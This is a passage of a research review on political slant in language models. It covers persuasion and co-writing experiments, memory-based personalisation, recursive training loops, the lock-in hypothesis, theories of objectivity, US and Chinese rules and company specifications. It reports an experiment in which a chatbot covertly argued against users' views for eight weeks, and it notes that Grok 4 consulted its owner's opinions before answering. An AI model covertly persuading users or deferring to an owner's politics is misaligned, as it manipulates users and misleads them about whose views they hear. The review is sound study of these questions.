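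Of the people who talked to a slanted version, 54 percent recognised the slant, and their views shifted about as much as the views of those who didn't. This comparison was not randomised and the groups were small, so it is weak evidence that noticing a slant offers no protection. The slanted versions used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but differed in what they emphasised. For example, the conservative version talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. This may be why many participants missed the slant.

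*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul and Ibrahim, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which voters who discussed a policy with a model moved towards its position by an average of 3.5 percentage points. The paper also compares 43 models with politicians, judges and voters. The models looked moderate overall because strongly partisan positions on different subjects cancelled out. A reader who asks about only one of those subjects gets the partisan position, so a model's average lean can understate its influence.

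### Writing with a slanted assistant

Writing assistants could contribute to the loop by changing what people think and what they publish. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text arguing for one side. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that people with this assistant were twice as likely as those writing without help to produce a paragraph agreeing with it. Their answers to a later survey also moved towards its view.

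*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a study led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, found a similar effect in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of felonies, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

The text can influence later models even if its author's opinion never changes. This may be common, because many of the political requests in Waight and colleagues' sample were for essays and documents. But neither of the writing experiments tracked whether the posts reached the web or a training corpus.

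### Whether warnings help

Williams-Ceci's team also warned some participants, either before or after they wrote, that the assistant was biased. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that neither warning reduced the assistant's influence.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, got a different result with a more partisan warning. They chose 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control works as its supporters hope. ChatGPT spent three rounds trying to talk each person out of one such belief. With no warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The drop was 0.86 points, or 28 percent smaller, among people who had first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the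 opposing party and had seen a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. A milder warning, without the material about the chief executive, made the drop 23 percent smaller.

The content of the warning may explain why the two studies disagree. DiGiuseppe and Robison gave another group a message about bias that named no party, and both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than that message did. People who read the stronger partisan warning also wrote more and argued more, as if defending their side. A writer using autocomplete has nobody to argue with, so even a partisan warning might have less effect.

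A partisan warning is a poor remedy for slant. ChatGPT was arguing for the economists' consensus in this experiment, so the warning helped people keep a view that was probably mistaken. The warning also left more than two-thirds of the conversation's persuasive effect in place.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

All of these experiments gave people a political conversation or writing task they might never have started themselves. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose their own subjects. They built a chatbot platform, let registered voters get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions. For eight weeks, one version argued against the user's position on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

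The hidden eight-week campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Another group used an ordinary version for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. That conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. If the question had been a ballot proposal, the open conversation would have changed the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by about 1 point. The hidden campaign's effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

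The hidden version brought up basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never encountered the subject, even though Velez and colleagues added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Hearing the argument at least once shifted people's views by only about 0.07 standard deviations. These users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than others did and were less inclined to keep using it.

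Unlike this campaign, an ordinary slant can affect many subjects at once, and it appears in full when a user asks about politics directly. Such questions are a small part of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which 5.75 percent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues. Years of exposure could have a larger effect than eight weeks did, but the weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing. The experiments with assigned conversations therefore show how much a slanted model can shift the views of someone who discusses politics with it, while Velez and colleagues' result is the better guide to how much it shifts the views of its users in general.

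### Answers that depend on the user

Lee's description of the loop assumes that a model pushes everyone in the same direction. Törnberg and Schimmel found that a single sentence about the user's politics changed the models' answers substantially, which suggests that a model might instead push conservatives and progressives apart. Most people never type such a sentence, but ChatGPT's memory feature draws on earlier conversations and may give the model similar clues.

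A Princeton team tested this in the four days before the American midterm elections of November 2026. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), 160 users in five states put the same questions to ChatGPT from their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told the memory setting.

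With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's party by a very small amount, an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly 0.08 points on the seven-point scale. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an answer given with memory would lean further towards the user's party than one given without it about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if memory had no effect.

The average hides some large differences. One Democrat in Michigan got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. But the judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. As in Fisher and colleagues' experiment, the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. The team says these results are preliminary and the numbers may change.

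### Measuring growth from one model to the next

The last link in the loop is training. To find out whether a slant grows there, one can put the training text and the model's output on the same scale, with neutral at zero, left-wing positions below it and right-wing positions above it. The amplification factor is then

A = lean of the output / lean of the training text

If A is 1, the model has only absorbed the slant. It has amplified the slant if A is above 1, reduced it if A is between 0 and 1, and reversed it if A is below 0. A depends on where the researcher sets zero on the scale of slant, and it becomes unreliable when the training text is close to neutral.

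Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, found in a single experiment that a political slant could grow, shrink or reverse. They trained a small model on tweets by American senators and had it write new ones. They added these to a pool with fresh human tweets, trained another model on a sample from the pool, and repeated the process over many generations. They tested five mixes of human tweets, ranging from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing. A larger model rated the political lean of the output.

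Very left-wing and very right-wing collections both led to more moderate output. A moderately left-wing collection led to output further to the left, and a moderately right-wing collection led to output slightly left of centre. Over the generations, neutral tweets became more common and extreme tweets on both sides became rarer.

A slant that fed on itself should have grown on both sides. The results look more like a drift towards one point slightly left of centre, whatever the starting lean. Suppose that point is −0.2 and the output ends up halfway between it and the human text:

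| Lean of the human text | Lean of the final output | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| −0.1 | −0.15 | 1.5 |
| +0.1 | −0.05 | −0.5 |
| +1.0 | +0.4 | 0.4 |

These invented numbers reproduce all the outcomes that Kovač and colleagues observed. The pull could come from the base models, because every generation started from a new base model that already had leanings. Repeating the experiment with base models that lean right would test this. If this explanation is correct, even the amplification on the moderate left moved towards the base models' position and would have stopped there.

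### A bias that grew

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, found clearer growth in a social rather than political bias. They trained a model with half a billion weights on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then repeatedly trained it on biographies it had generated. After each round, they tested the model on real biographies by having it choose between two professions for each person.

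The gender gap for each profession was the model's accuracy on men minus its accuracy on women. The combined gap was the square root of the average squared gap across professions. In the main experiment, the model wrote its biographies by continuing the first 30 tokens of real ones. After five rounds, the combined gap had grown from 13.2 to 19.4 percentage points. The model recognised male nurses 9 points less often than female nurses at the start and 43 points less often by the end.

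They also trained a model on the human biographies alone for the same number of rounds. In other versions, the model wrote new biographies from a few examples, or each round began with a fresh copy of the model. The last column gives scores on a general knowledge test, where the model scored 42.1 at the start.

| Text used after the first round | Highest later gap | Final gap | Final knowledge score |
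|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies | 12.6 | 12.6 | 34.6 |
| Model's continuations, same model throughout | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1 |
| Model's continuations, fresh copy each round | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1 |
| Written from examples, same model throughout | 18.8 | 13.5 | 24.6 |
| Written from examples, fresh copy each round | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3 |

The human-text control separates the effect of synthetic text from that of repeated training. Knowledge fell in the control too, so most of the knowledge loss in the main experiment probably came from training repeatedly on a narrow set of biographies. The bias gap, however, did not grow in the control. After five rounds, the model trained only on human text scored 34.6 on the knowledge test and had a bias gap of 12.6 points. The model trained for one round on human text and four on its own continuations scored about the same on knowledge, 33.8, but its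 bias gap was 20.4 points.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before general ability declines. In the first round of the main experiment, the gap did rise to 15.8 while knowledge hardly changed. But the largest increase in the gap came in the fourth round, after the knowledge score had dropped by nearly 7 points. The versions that used a fresh copy each round support the claim better, because their gaps grew with a much smaller loss of knowledge.

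When the same model kept training on text written from examples, its gap rose and then fell almost back to where it began. By then, it scored about the same on a knowledge test as random guessing among four options would, so the smaller gap may reflect poor performance more than fairness. The study covers one small model and one kind of bias, and nobody has shown that a political slant grows in the same way.

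### Fresh text and filtering

In practice, developers mix model-written text with human text, which can stop a slant from growing indefinitely. Suppose the human text has a fixed lean h, model-written text makes up a share s of each new corpus, and every model has the same amplification factor A. The lean b then changes from one model to the next according to

b_next = A · [(1 − s) · h + s · b]

As long as s · A is below 1, the lean settles at

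b_final = A · (1 − s) · h / (1 − s · A)

If the human lean is 10 and the amplification factor is 1.2, every model trained without model-written text has a lean of 12. The lean levels off at about 12.9 if a quarter of the corpus is model-written and at 15 if half is. It keeps growing to the end of the scale only if the model-written share exceeds five-sixths. The constant factor is a simplification, as Kovač and colleagues' results show, and the human lean would rise if readers adopted the models' views.

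Kovač and colleagues measured how well human text protects the quality and variety of what models write, though they did not measure political lean separately. In a collection of ordinary tweets, they found almost no loss when models wrote one-sixteenth of the text added in each generation. Losses grew as that share rose, then levelled off once it reached about half. Influence rarely crossed from one kind of text to another. When they trained models on Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia text together, the properties of the Reddit posts had little effect on the encyclopedia paragraphs the models wrote. A slant that grew on one social network might therefore stay largely within that style of writing.

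Some corpora, including the *K2-Horizon* team's, already contain a large share of model-written text. But developers produce that text for a purpose and can check it, unlike model-written text they unknowingly collect from the web.

Filtering the web is harder because slanted text can be fluent and accurate in every detail, so a filter that removes only obvious spam will miss it. Removing known sources still leaves copies of their text on other sites, as happens with state propaganda. Filters can also introduce a slant if they remove one side's writing more often. Proskurina and colleagues did not test any filter, so their results show what could happen when developers take no precautions.

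### Whether false beliefs could lock in

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that the feedback loop between models and their users will eventually lead a whole population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. They attribute this to double counting. A user tells a model what she thinks, and the model learns the view from her and from others like her. When the model later repeats it, she takes this as independent confirmation and becomes more confident. The model then learns from her increased confidence.

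They describe this with one model and N − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity from noisy observations. The model gives each user's belief a weight λ₁, and each user gives the model's belief a weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as trustworthy as one's own. The group locks in to a false belief if

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor by which existing confidence grows each time it passes from the users to the model and back. With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the factor is 4, so old confidence quadruples each time while new observations add only a steady amount, and early errors soon overwhelm anything learned later. With both weights at 0.05, the factor is 0.25 and the returning confidence shrinks each time. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group's estimate reaches the truth with probability 1 at or below the threshold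 and with probability 0 above it.

With a million users, a chatbot would need only tiny weights to meet the condition, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the model averaged its users' beliefs, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the condition would reduce to λ₂ > 1, meaning users would have to trust the model more than themselves. The proof shows that enough mutual trust leads to lock-in, but it doesn't measure how much trust there is.

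Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 artificial people, all played by a small OpenAI model. They held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" whose only information was the group's beliefs. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. This illustrates the mechanism, but the simulated people were told how much to trust the authority and never encountered new evidence.

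For real-world evidence, the researchers analysed a year of WildChat conversations from about 167,000 users and measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were. On moral, political and religious subjects, variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward after each of three model updates, as the hypothesis predicts if newer models have absorbed more of their users' views. When the researchers tracked the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

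Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and do not know why the drops occurred. Messages show what people ask a chatbot about rather than what they believe, and a narrower range of ideas is not necessarily less accurate. Velez and colleagues found a small effect in ordinary use, which also suggests that λ₂ is low for many people, at least on a subject they seldom discuss with a chatbot.

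Models also learn from sources other than their users' opinions, such as mathematical problems with checkable answers, and people can check claims elsewhere. Qiu and colleagues accept that both work against lock-in but leave open how strongly. They suggest that AI companies could investigate this with randomised experiments on their own users. Outside researchers could run smaller experiments with a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers before the user sees them.

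## What objectivity could mean as a goal, and who decides

Stopping a slant from spreading requires some idea of what an unslanted answer would look like. People who ask for objective AI usually want one of four things: accuracy regardless of which side it favors, neutrality on questions of value, fair representation of many views, or the closest a model can get to neutrality, given that none can fully achieve it. A model that does well by one of these standards can do badly by another. Governments and companies have nonetheless begun to write their chosen standards into contracts and training documents.

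### What philosophers mean by objectivity

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel treats a view as more objective the less it depends on the particular makeup and position of the person who holds it. "It's five degrees" is more objective than "it's cold today" because it depends much less on the speaker. Nagel also thought this method had limits, because a description from no particular position leaves out things such as what pain feels like. A language model learns from millions of writers, but combining their positions does not produce a view from nowhere. If most of them share a mistake, the combination will contain it too.

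Helen Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that objectivity belongs to communities more than to individuals. A community is objective to the extent that it has recognised places for criticism, changes its views in response, shares public standards and gives qualified members equal intellectual authority. On this account, a chatbot's objectivity would depend on whether outsiders can examine its rules and tests, and whether the company changes anything when they find a fault, so it makes little sense to judge the chatbot by itself.

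Sandra Harding worried that criticism within a community won't expose an assumption that everyone in it shares. Her remedy, "strong objectivity", was to begin research from the lives of people disadvantaged by existing social arrangements, because they have more reason to notice what others take for granted. Bender and colleagues make a similar complaint, that web text overrepresents dominant views. Critics reply that disadvantaged groups disagree with one another, and that a person's social position doesn't guarantee that they are right about a subject such as inflation. Harding's proposal is more defensible for choosing questions than for deciding whose answers to accept.

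### Accuracy, whichever side it pleases

The case for putting accuracy first is that many political arguments depend on facts, and a fact is no less true because one party denies it. If one party makes more false claims than another, an accurate model will contradict that party more often, and making it contradict them equally often would mislead people. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) accept part of this argument in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They note that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so strict neutrality may require a model to include misinformation.

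Accuracy doesn't determine which facts to mention. An answer about the minimum wage can pass a fact-check and still favour one side because of whose income it reports. Someone also has to decide which claims count as established, and a developer or government with that power can present its own politics as the truth. Asking for all the relevant facts helps, but people with different values disagree about what is relevant.

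### Neutrality on questions of value

Supporters of neutrality point out that people who agree on all the facts about abortion can still disagree about whether it should be legal. They argue that no company has special authority to settle such a question for its users. Fisher and colleagues add that neutrality respects people's freedom to decide for themselves, and that universities and news organisations have similar reasons for adopting it.

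Staying out of an argument can still favour one side. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a user who asks what share of a budget should go to schools. If the model avoids the question by giving the current share, 30 percent, the user may take the figure as an endorsement. They also argue that inaction implicitly helps whichever side is stronger. That argument is more convincing for governments than for chatbots, because a state that ignores a dispute leaves the balance of power unchanged, while a chatbot that sets out both cases at least shows the reader the weaker side's arguments.

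A harder problem is deciding which questions are about values. Someone who believes that a fetus is a person, or that taxation is theft, may regard that belief as a fact. A developer has to separate questions of value from questions of fact before it can be neutral about any of them, and how it does so is open to political dispute.

### Many views, in one model or across several

A model could instead present every reasonable view and let the reader choose. Fisher and colleagues call this "reasonable pluralism", after the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people in a free society will always hold conflicting but reasonable beliefs. Rawls deliberately left "reasonable" vague, which a developer writing instructions for a model can't easily do. Ceron and colleagues object that giving all opinions an equal chance could even violate constitutions or human rights, and they give defences of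 Nazism as an example. They would rather developers document what is in the training data, so that others can trace a model's behaviour to it.

Wikipedia's neutrality rule gives views space in proportion to their support in reliable sources. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit, used language models to judge the neutrality of Wikipedia and xAI's rival encyclopedia, Grokipedia. It based its definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's rule because Grokipedia did not supply one. To check whether this favoured Wikipedia, the researchers removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles. The direction of the verdicts hardly changed, so the wording of the definition mattered little, but the models may have learned something like Wikipedia's idea of neutrality in training.

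Variety could also come from having many models with different slants, as a newsstand has papers with different editorial lines. Fisher and colleagues define this "neutrality through diversity" as

Var({M_1(x), …, M_n(x)}) > k

where M_i(x) is the answer of model i to the prompt x, and k is a chosen minimum. This definition is too weak. Put three models at −8, −5 and −2 on a left-to-right scale, and the variance is 6. Put them at −2, 0 and +2, and it is only 2.7. With k set at 5, the three left-wing models would pass and the more balanced set would fail. A better definition would also require the models to cover both sides.

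Even a balanced market might not produce well-informed readers, because people tend to prefer models that reinforce their own views. Each person could end up seeing only one slant.

### Neutrality as something to approximate

Fisher and colleagues conclude that full neutrality is impossible. They argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderation is also a political position and the idea of neutrality already favours values such as tolerance and civility. Nobody can fully verify neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hard to know. A model also samples its answers, so it could be neutral on average and still give a particular user a slanted reply.

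They take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and propose eight ways to get closer to it:

| Approach | What happens | A main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | It may withhold useful information, such as a minority's legal rights |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information instead | The information can imply an opinion |
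| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | A label identifies a slanted answer | The answer can still persuade |
| Uniform neutrality | Every user gets similar answers | The model can't adapt to a user's needs |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's slant | Users hear their own views repeated |
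| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known slants | The slants remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different slants | Some of the models may spread misinformation |

These approaches don't all approximate the same target. If a conservative and a progressive ask the same question, uniform neutrality calls for similar answers and reflective neutrality for different ones. Mirroring a user is also hard to distinguish from the sycophancy that Törnberg and Schimmel measured. Still, people can often agree that one answer is less slanted than another without agreeing on a neutral point. For example, a reply that recommends a candidate is further from neutral than one that lists both candidates' policies.

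A small test in the same paper illustrates the argument for impossibility, perhaps unintentionally. Fisher and colleagues wrote 48 statements from the articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, turned them into questions, and decided that a model should answer these directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead gave several viewpoints 68.8 percent of the time and avoided the question 16.7 percent of the time, and they describe it as the most cautious of the models. Expecting direct answers treats human rights as settled, which is a political position, even if many people would endorse it.

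### False balance and false certainty

Accuracy and neutrality conflict most clearly when the evidence favours one side. Fisher and colleagues cite whether human activity causes climate change as a hard case for fixed rules about when to present several views. The planet's surface warmed by about 1.06°C between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 report put the human contribution at 1.07°C, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C, so even the lowest figure in that range is about three-quarters of the warming.

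A model could give equal space to human and natural causes of global warming without writing a false sentence, since the sun's output does vary. But readers would come away thinking that scientists were evenly divided. American newspapers made this mistake for years. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles from four leading newspapers and found that just over half gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes.

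The origin of Covid-19 illustrates the opposite mistake. In February 2021, Facebook began removing posts that claimed the virus was man-made. It stopped in May, as American officials reopened the question. In 2025, an advisory group to the World Health Organization judged that the available evidence favoured an animal origin but could not rule out a laboratory accident, partly because China had not shared data the group had requested. A chatbot trained to call every version of the laboratory theory a debunked conspiracy would have expressed much more certainty than the evidence justified.

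Both errors give a claim the wrong probability. In the earlier forecasting formula, a forecast f adds (f − q)² to the expected penalty when the evidence supports a probability of q. If the evidence makes it 99 percent likely that humans caused most of the warming, an answer that implies 50 percent adds 0.24. If an animal origin for the virus were 70 percent likely, an answer that implied 99 percent would add 0.08. A test that rewarded equal space for both sides would encourage the climate error. One that scored answers against the official consensus of early 2021 would have encouraged the Covid error.

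### When training for truth moves a model left

Training a model to be truthful might also change its politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested this by training reward models based on three sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 6.9 billion weights, each on four collections of truths and falsehoods. One was TruthfulQA, a set of common misconceptions that Joshi and colleagues also used. The others covered claims based on Wikipedia, school science, and 4,000 very obvious facts and falsehoods written by language models.

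Each training example paired a true statement with a false one. The usual penalty for this kind of training is

L = −log σ(r_true − r_false)

where r is the score and σ converts the difference into a probability. The penalty shrinks as the model scores the true statement further above the false one. Fulay and colleagues then had the 12 trained models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on matching topics. In 11 of the 12 cases, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further. Three existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left.

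Fulay and colleagues checked whether the training collections were slanted by searching them for political content. They found it in about 2 percent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 percent of the others, including 35 science questions about climate change. They removed what they found before training, so overt political content probably isn't the cause.

Style could also explain the lean. If false statements and right-leaning ones both used the word "not" more often, a model could learn to give lower scores to statements containing it. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a much simpler model that used only short runs of words. On the obvious facts, it showed a similar lean, so style may explain that result. On the other three collections, its lean had no clear relationship to the larger models' lean.

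The results by topic don't fit well with the most discussed explanation, that left-leaning claims are more often true. The table gives the score for right-leaning statements minus the score for left-leaning ones, in the models' arbitrary units.

| Topic | Models trained on truths | Models trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
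| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.35 |
| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Minimum wage | −0.01 | −0.60 |
| Taxation | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 | −0.48 |

If the models trained on truths in Fulay and colleagues' study had learned to recognise facts, their lean should have been strongest on climate change, where the evidence is firmest. It was more than three times as strong on labour unions as on climate change, and it reversed on the death penalty. These figures are the sum of the overall lean in the study's regression and the adjustment for each topic.

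The lean could also come from pretraining. Pythia's corpus leans left by Ceron and colleagues' count, and Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit preferences from their base models. Or the models may have learned to imitate the kind of writer who tends to be accurate. If people who are accurate about blood types also tend to vote for the left, a model could learn their politics along with their accuracy, even on political questions that don't turn on facts. The test statements could also contribute, because GPT-3.5 wrote them and may have made the left-leaning ones more persuasive. Training the same Pythia models on something unrelated to truth, such as spelling, would show how much of the lean was there from the start.

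There seems to be no direct replication, but two later studies are relevant to the result. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) found that ChatGPT rejected statements about the AfD, a German far-right party, disproportionately often, even when it lacked the relevant knowledge. Its knowledge of the two right-wing parties in the study was firmer than that of the two left-leaning ones, so knowledge alone can't explain the pattern.

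*Persona Perspectives* (2026) describes a more direct test. The researchers trained classifiers to tell true statements from false ones based on a model's internal activity, using only uncontroversial statements. They then applied the classifiers to 360 statements on subjects such as election fraud while the model played a liberal or a conservative. They hypothesized that the classifiers would label the same claim true in one role and false in the other. If so, what a model learns as "truth" depends partly on the role it is playing.

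### The American rules

President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets accuracy and neutrality as two principles for language models that US federal agencies buy. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to apply these principles.

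Under the "truth-seeking" principle, models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must favour no party and must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) shows that the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of a dogma. Vought left the example out. A neutrality rule whose only example comes from one side invites suspicion that officials will enforce it against that side.

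The neutrality principle also forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This ban may not cover much of the slant researchers have measured, because it comes from web text and raters' tastes, which nobody chose for their politics. A developer could also keep a deliberate slant by disclosing it, much as Fisher and colleagues' system transparency would allow.

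Vought set no pass mark for either principle. Agencies must collect a model's usage policy, technical summary and user guides, and vendors must provide a way to report bad outputs. An agency that wants more can ask about system prompts, content filters, changes made to satisfy foreign governments, and the results of bias tests. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

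By late 2026, agencies were applying the principles unevenly. The Pentagon issued contract templates on 20 October and told its buyers that compliance was mandatory, Harper reports. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, had loosened its requirements. Its final clause mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on encoding partisan judgments, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

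Vice President JD Vance has argued for government pressure. In a speech on 1 December, he accused the makers of nearly every major model of building secular and progressive views into its answers, according to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). The American evidence supports him on the direction of the lean, but much less clearly on whether companies intended it. Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, replies that Vance left out the one owner who has been caught pushing his politics into a model, Elon Musk.

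Other critics object to the rules themselves. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other organisations told the GSA that its earlier draft never explained how to implement or measure "objectivity". They warned that an administration could use undefined standards to press developers into serving its political aims, which could make models less accurate. BSA (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked the GSA to use widely available tests instead of undisclosed government ones. ACT (2026), another trade group, feared that secret methods would let agencies end contracts arbitrarily. Secret tests also fail Longino's conditions, because people outside the government can't criticise a standard they haven't seen.

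The final clause addressed some of these objections. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomed the changes as a sign of how unworkable the requirement had been. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation agreed that the government should check models for bias but worried that "ideological content" could mean whatever an official wanted.

### China's rules

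The American rules cover what the government buys, while China's cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China and are not presented as politically neutral. Under the Interim Measures that took effect in August 2023, providers must uphold "core socialist values". Their services must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or that harms the country's image. An earlier draft required all generated content to be true and accurate. The final version requires effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability, which is more realistic for a technology that makes mistakes.

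A technical standard published in 2024 turned these rules into tests. A provider keeps one set of questions that its model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. Because the second set includes questions about China's political system and history, a provider can't comply by making its model refuse all political questions.

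The Chinese government defends such control as a matter of sovereignty and social stability. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called on AI companies to obey the laws of the countries they serve and opposed the use of AI to manipulate public opinion. Critics call the rules censorship. An accurate account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 could break them, so providers have a strong reason to put the rules ahead of accuracy when the two conflict.

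An American government would find it hard to regulate private chatbots in this way. Fisher and colleagues point out that the First Amendment protects companies' speech as well as individuals', and that the Supreme Court has treated content moderation decisions as protected speech. That helps explain why the order on "woke AI" works through government purchasing.

### What the companies publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each published a version of the goal. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, under "Seek the truth together", OpenAI told the model to have no agenda of its own and to describe significant views fairly, giving most weight to the best-supported arguments. On moral questions, the model should generally set out the considerations without taking a side, except where basic human rights are at stake. This combines accuracy, neutrality and pluralism, and leaves the model to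 work out which applies. But publishing the rule lets critics hold the company to it. When Schaul found that most of the short answers from OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments, readers could compare that with what the company had promised.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who must serve people of all political views. It says Claude should by default use neutral terms and keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. It also warns against false balance, and applies this reticence mainly to questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. This distinction is sensible, but Anthropic still decides which questions qualify. A follower of Harding would add that a civil servant's neutrality can leave unfair arrangements in place.

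xAI puts accuracy first. Musk has said since 2023 that he wants a "maximally truth-seeking" AI, and in 2025 the company's published instructions told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased. Supporters see this as a correction to rivals that defer too readily to established institutions. But distrust of the press is a political attitude too, and the instruction gave Grok no equivalent warning about its owner. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. They could see this because Grok displayed its searches, and xAI changed the instructions within days.

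## Methods for training models to be more objective, and their results

Publishing a rule doesn't make a model follow it, so developers who want a more objective model can also change the text it learns from, reward balanced answers, or reward conclusions that later prove correct. These methods have measurably improved balance and forecasting. It is much less clear that they make models more accurate about politics, partly because few of the tests measure this.

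### Filtering and balancing the training text

*TildeOpen LLM* describes how Tilde, a Latvian company, tried to keep Russian state propaganda out of a model with 30 billion weights that covers 34 European languages. Tilde first dropped all pages from blacklisted websites. Its researchers still found anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in the Russian text, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary. They deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

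The second step filters by subject, so it would probably remove a Russian journalist's report on war crimes along with the propaganda about them. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 Russian documents about the war, of which 900 repeat the Kremlin's account and 100 dispute it. If a blacklist removes 600 of the 900, the Kremlin's share falls from 90 to 75 percent. If a subject filter then removes nine-tenths of the remaining documents regardless of viewpoint, 30 that repeat the Kremlin's account and 10 that dispute it are left. The Kremlin's share is still 75 percent, and a model learns to match that share during pretraining. The subject filter may still help, because a model with so little Russian text about the war has to rely more on what it learned in other languages.

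Tilde's published benchmarks cover grammar, reading comprehension, general knowledge and school exams, so they can't show whether the filtering reduced the model's slant.

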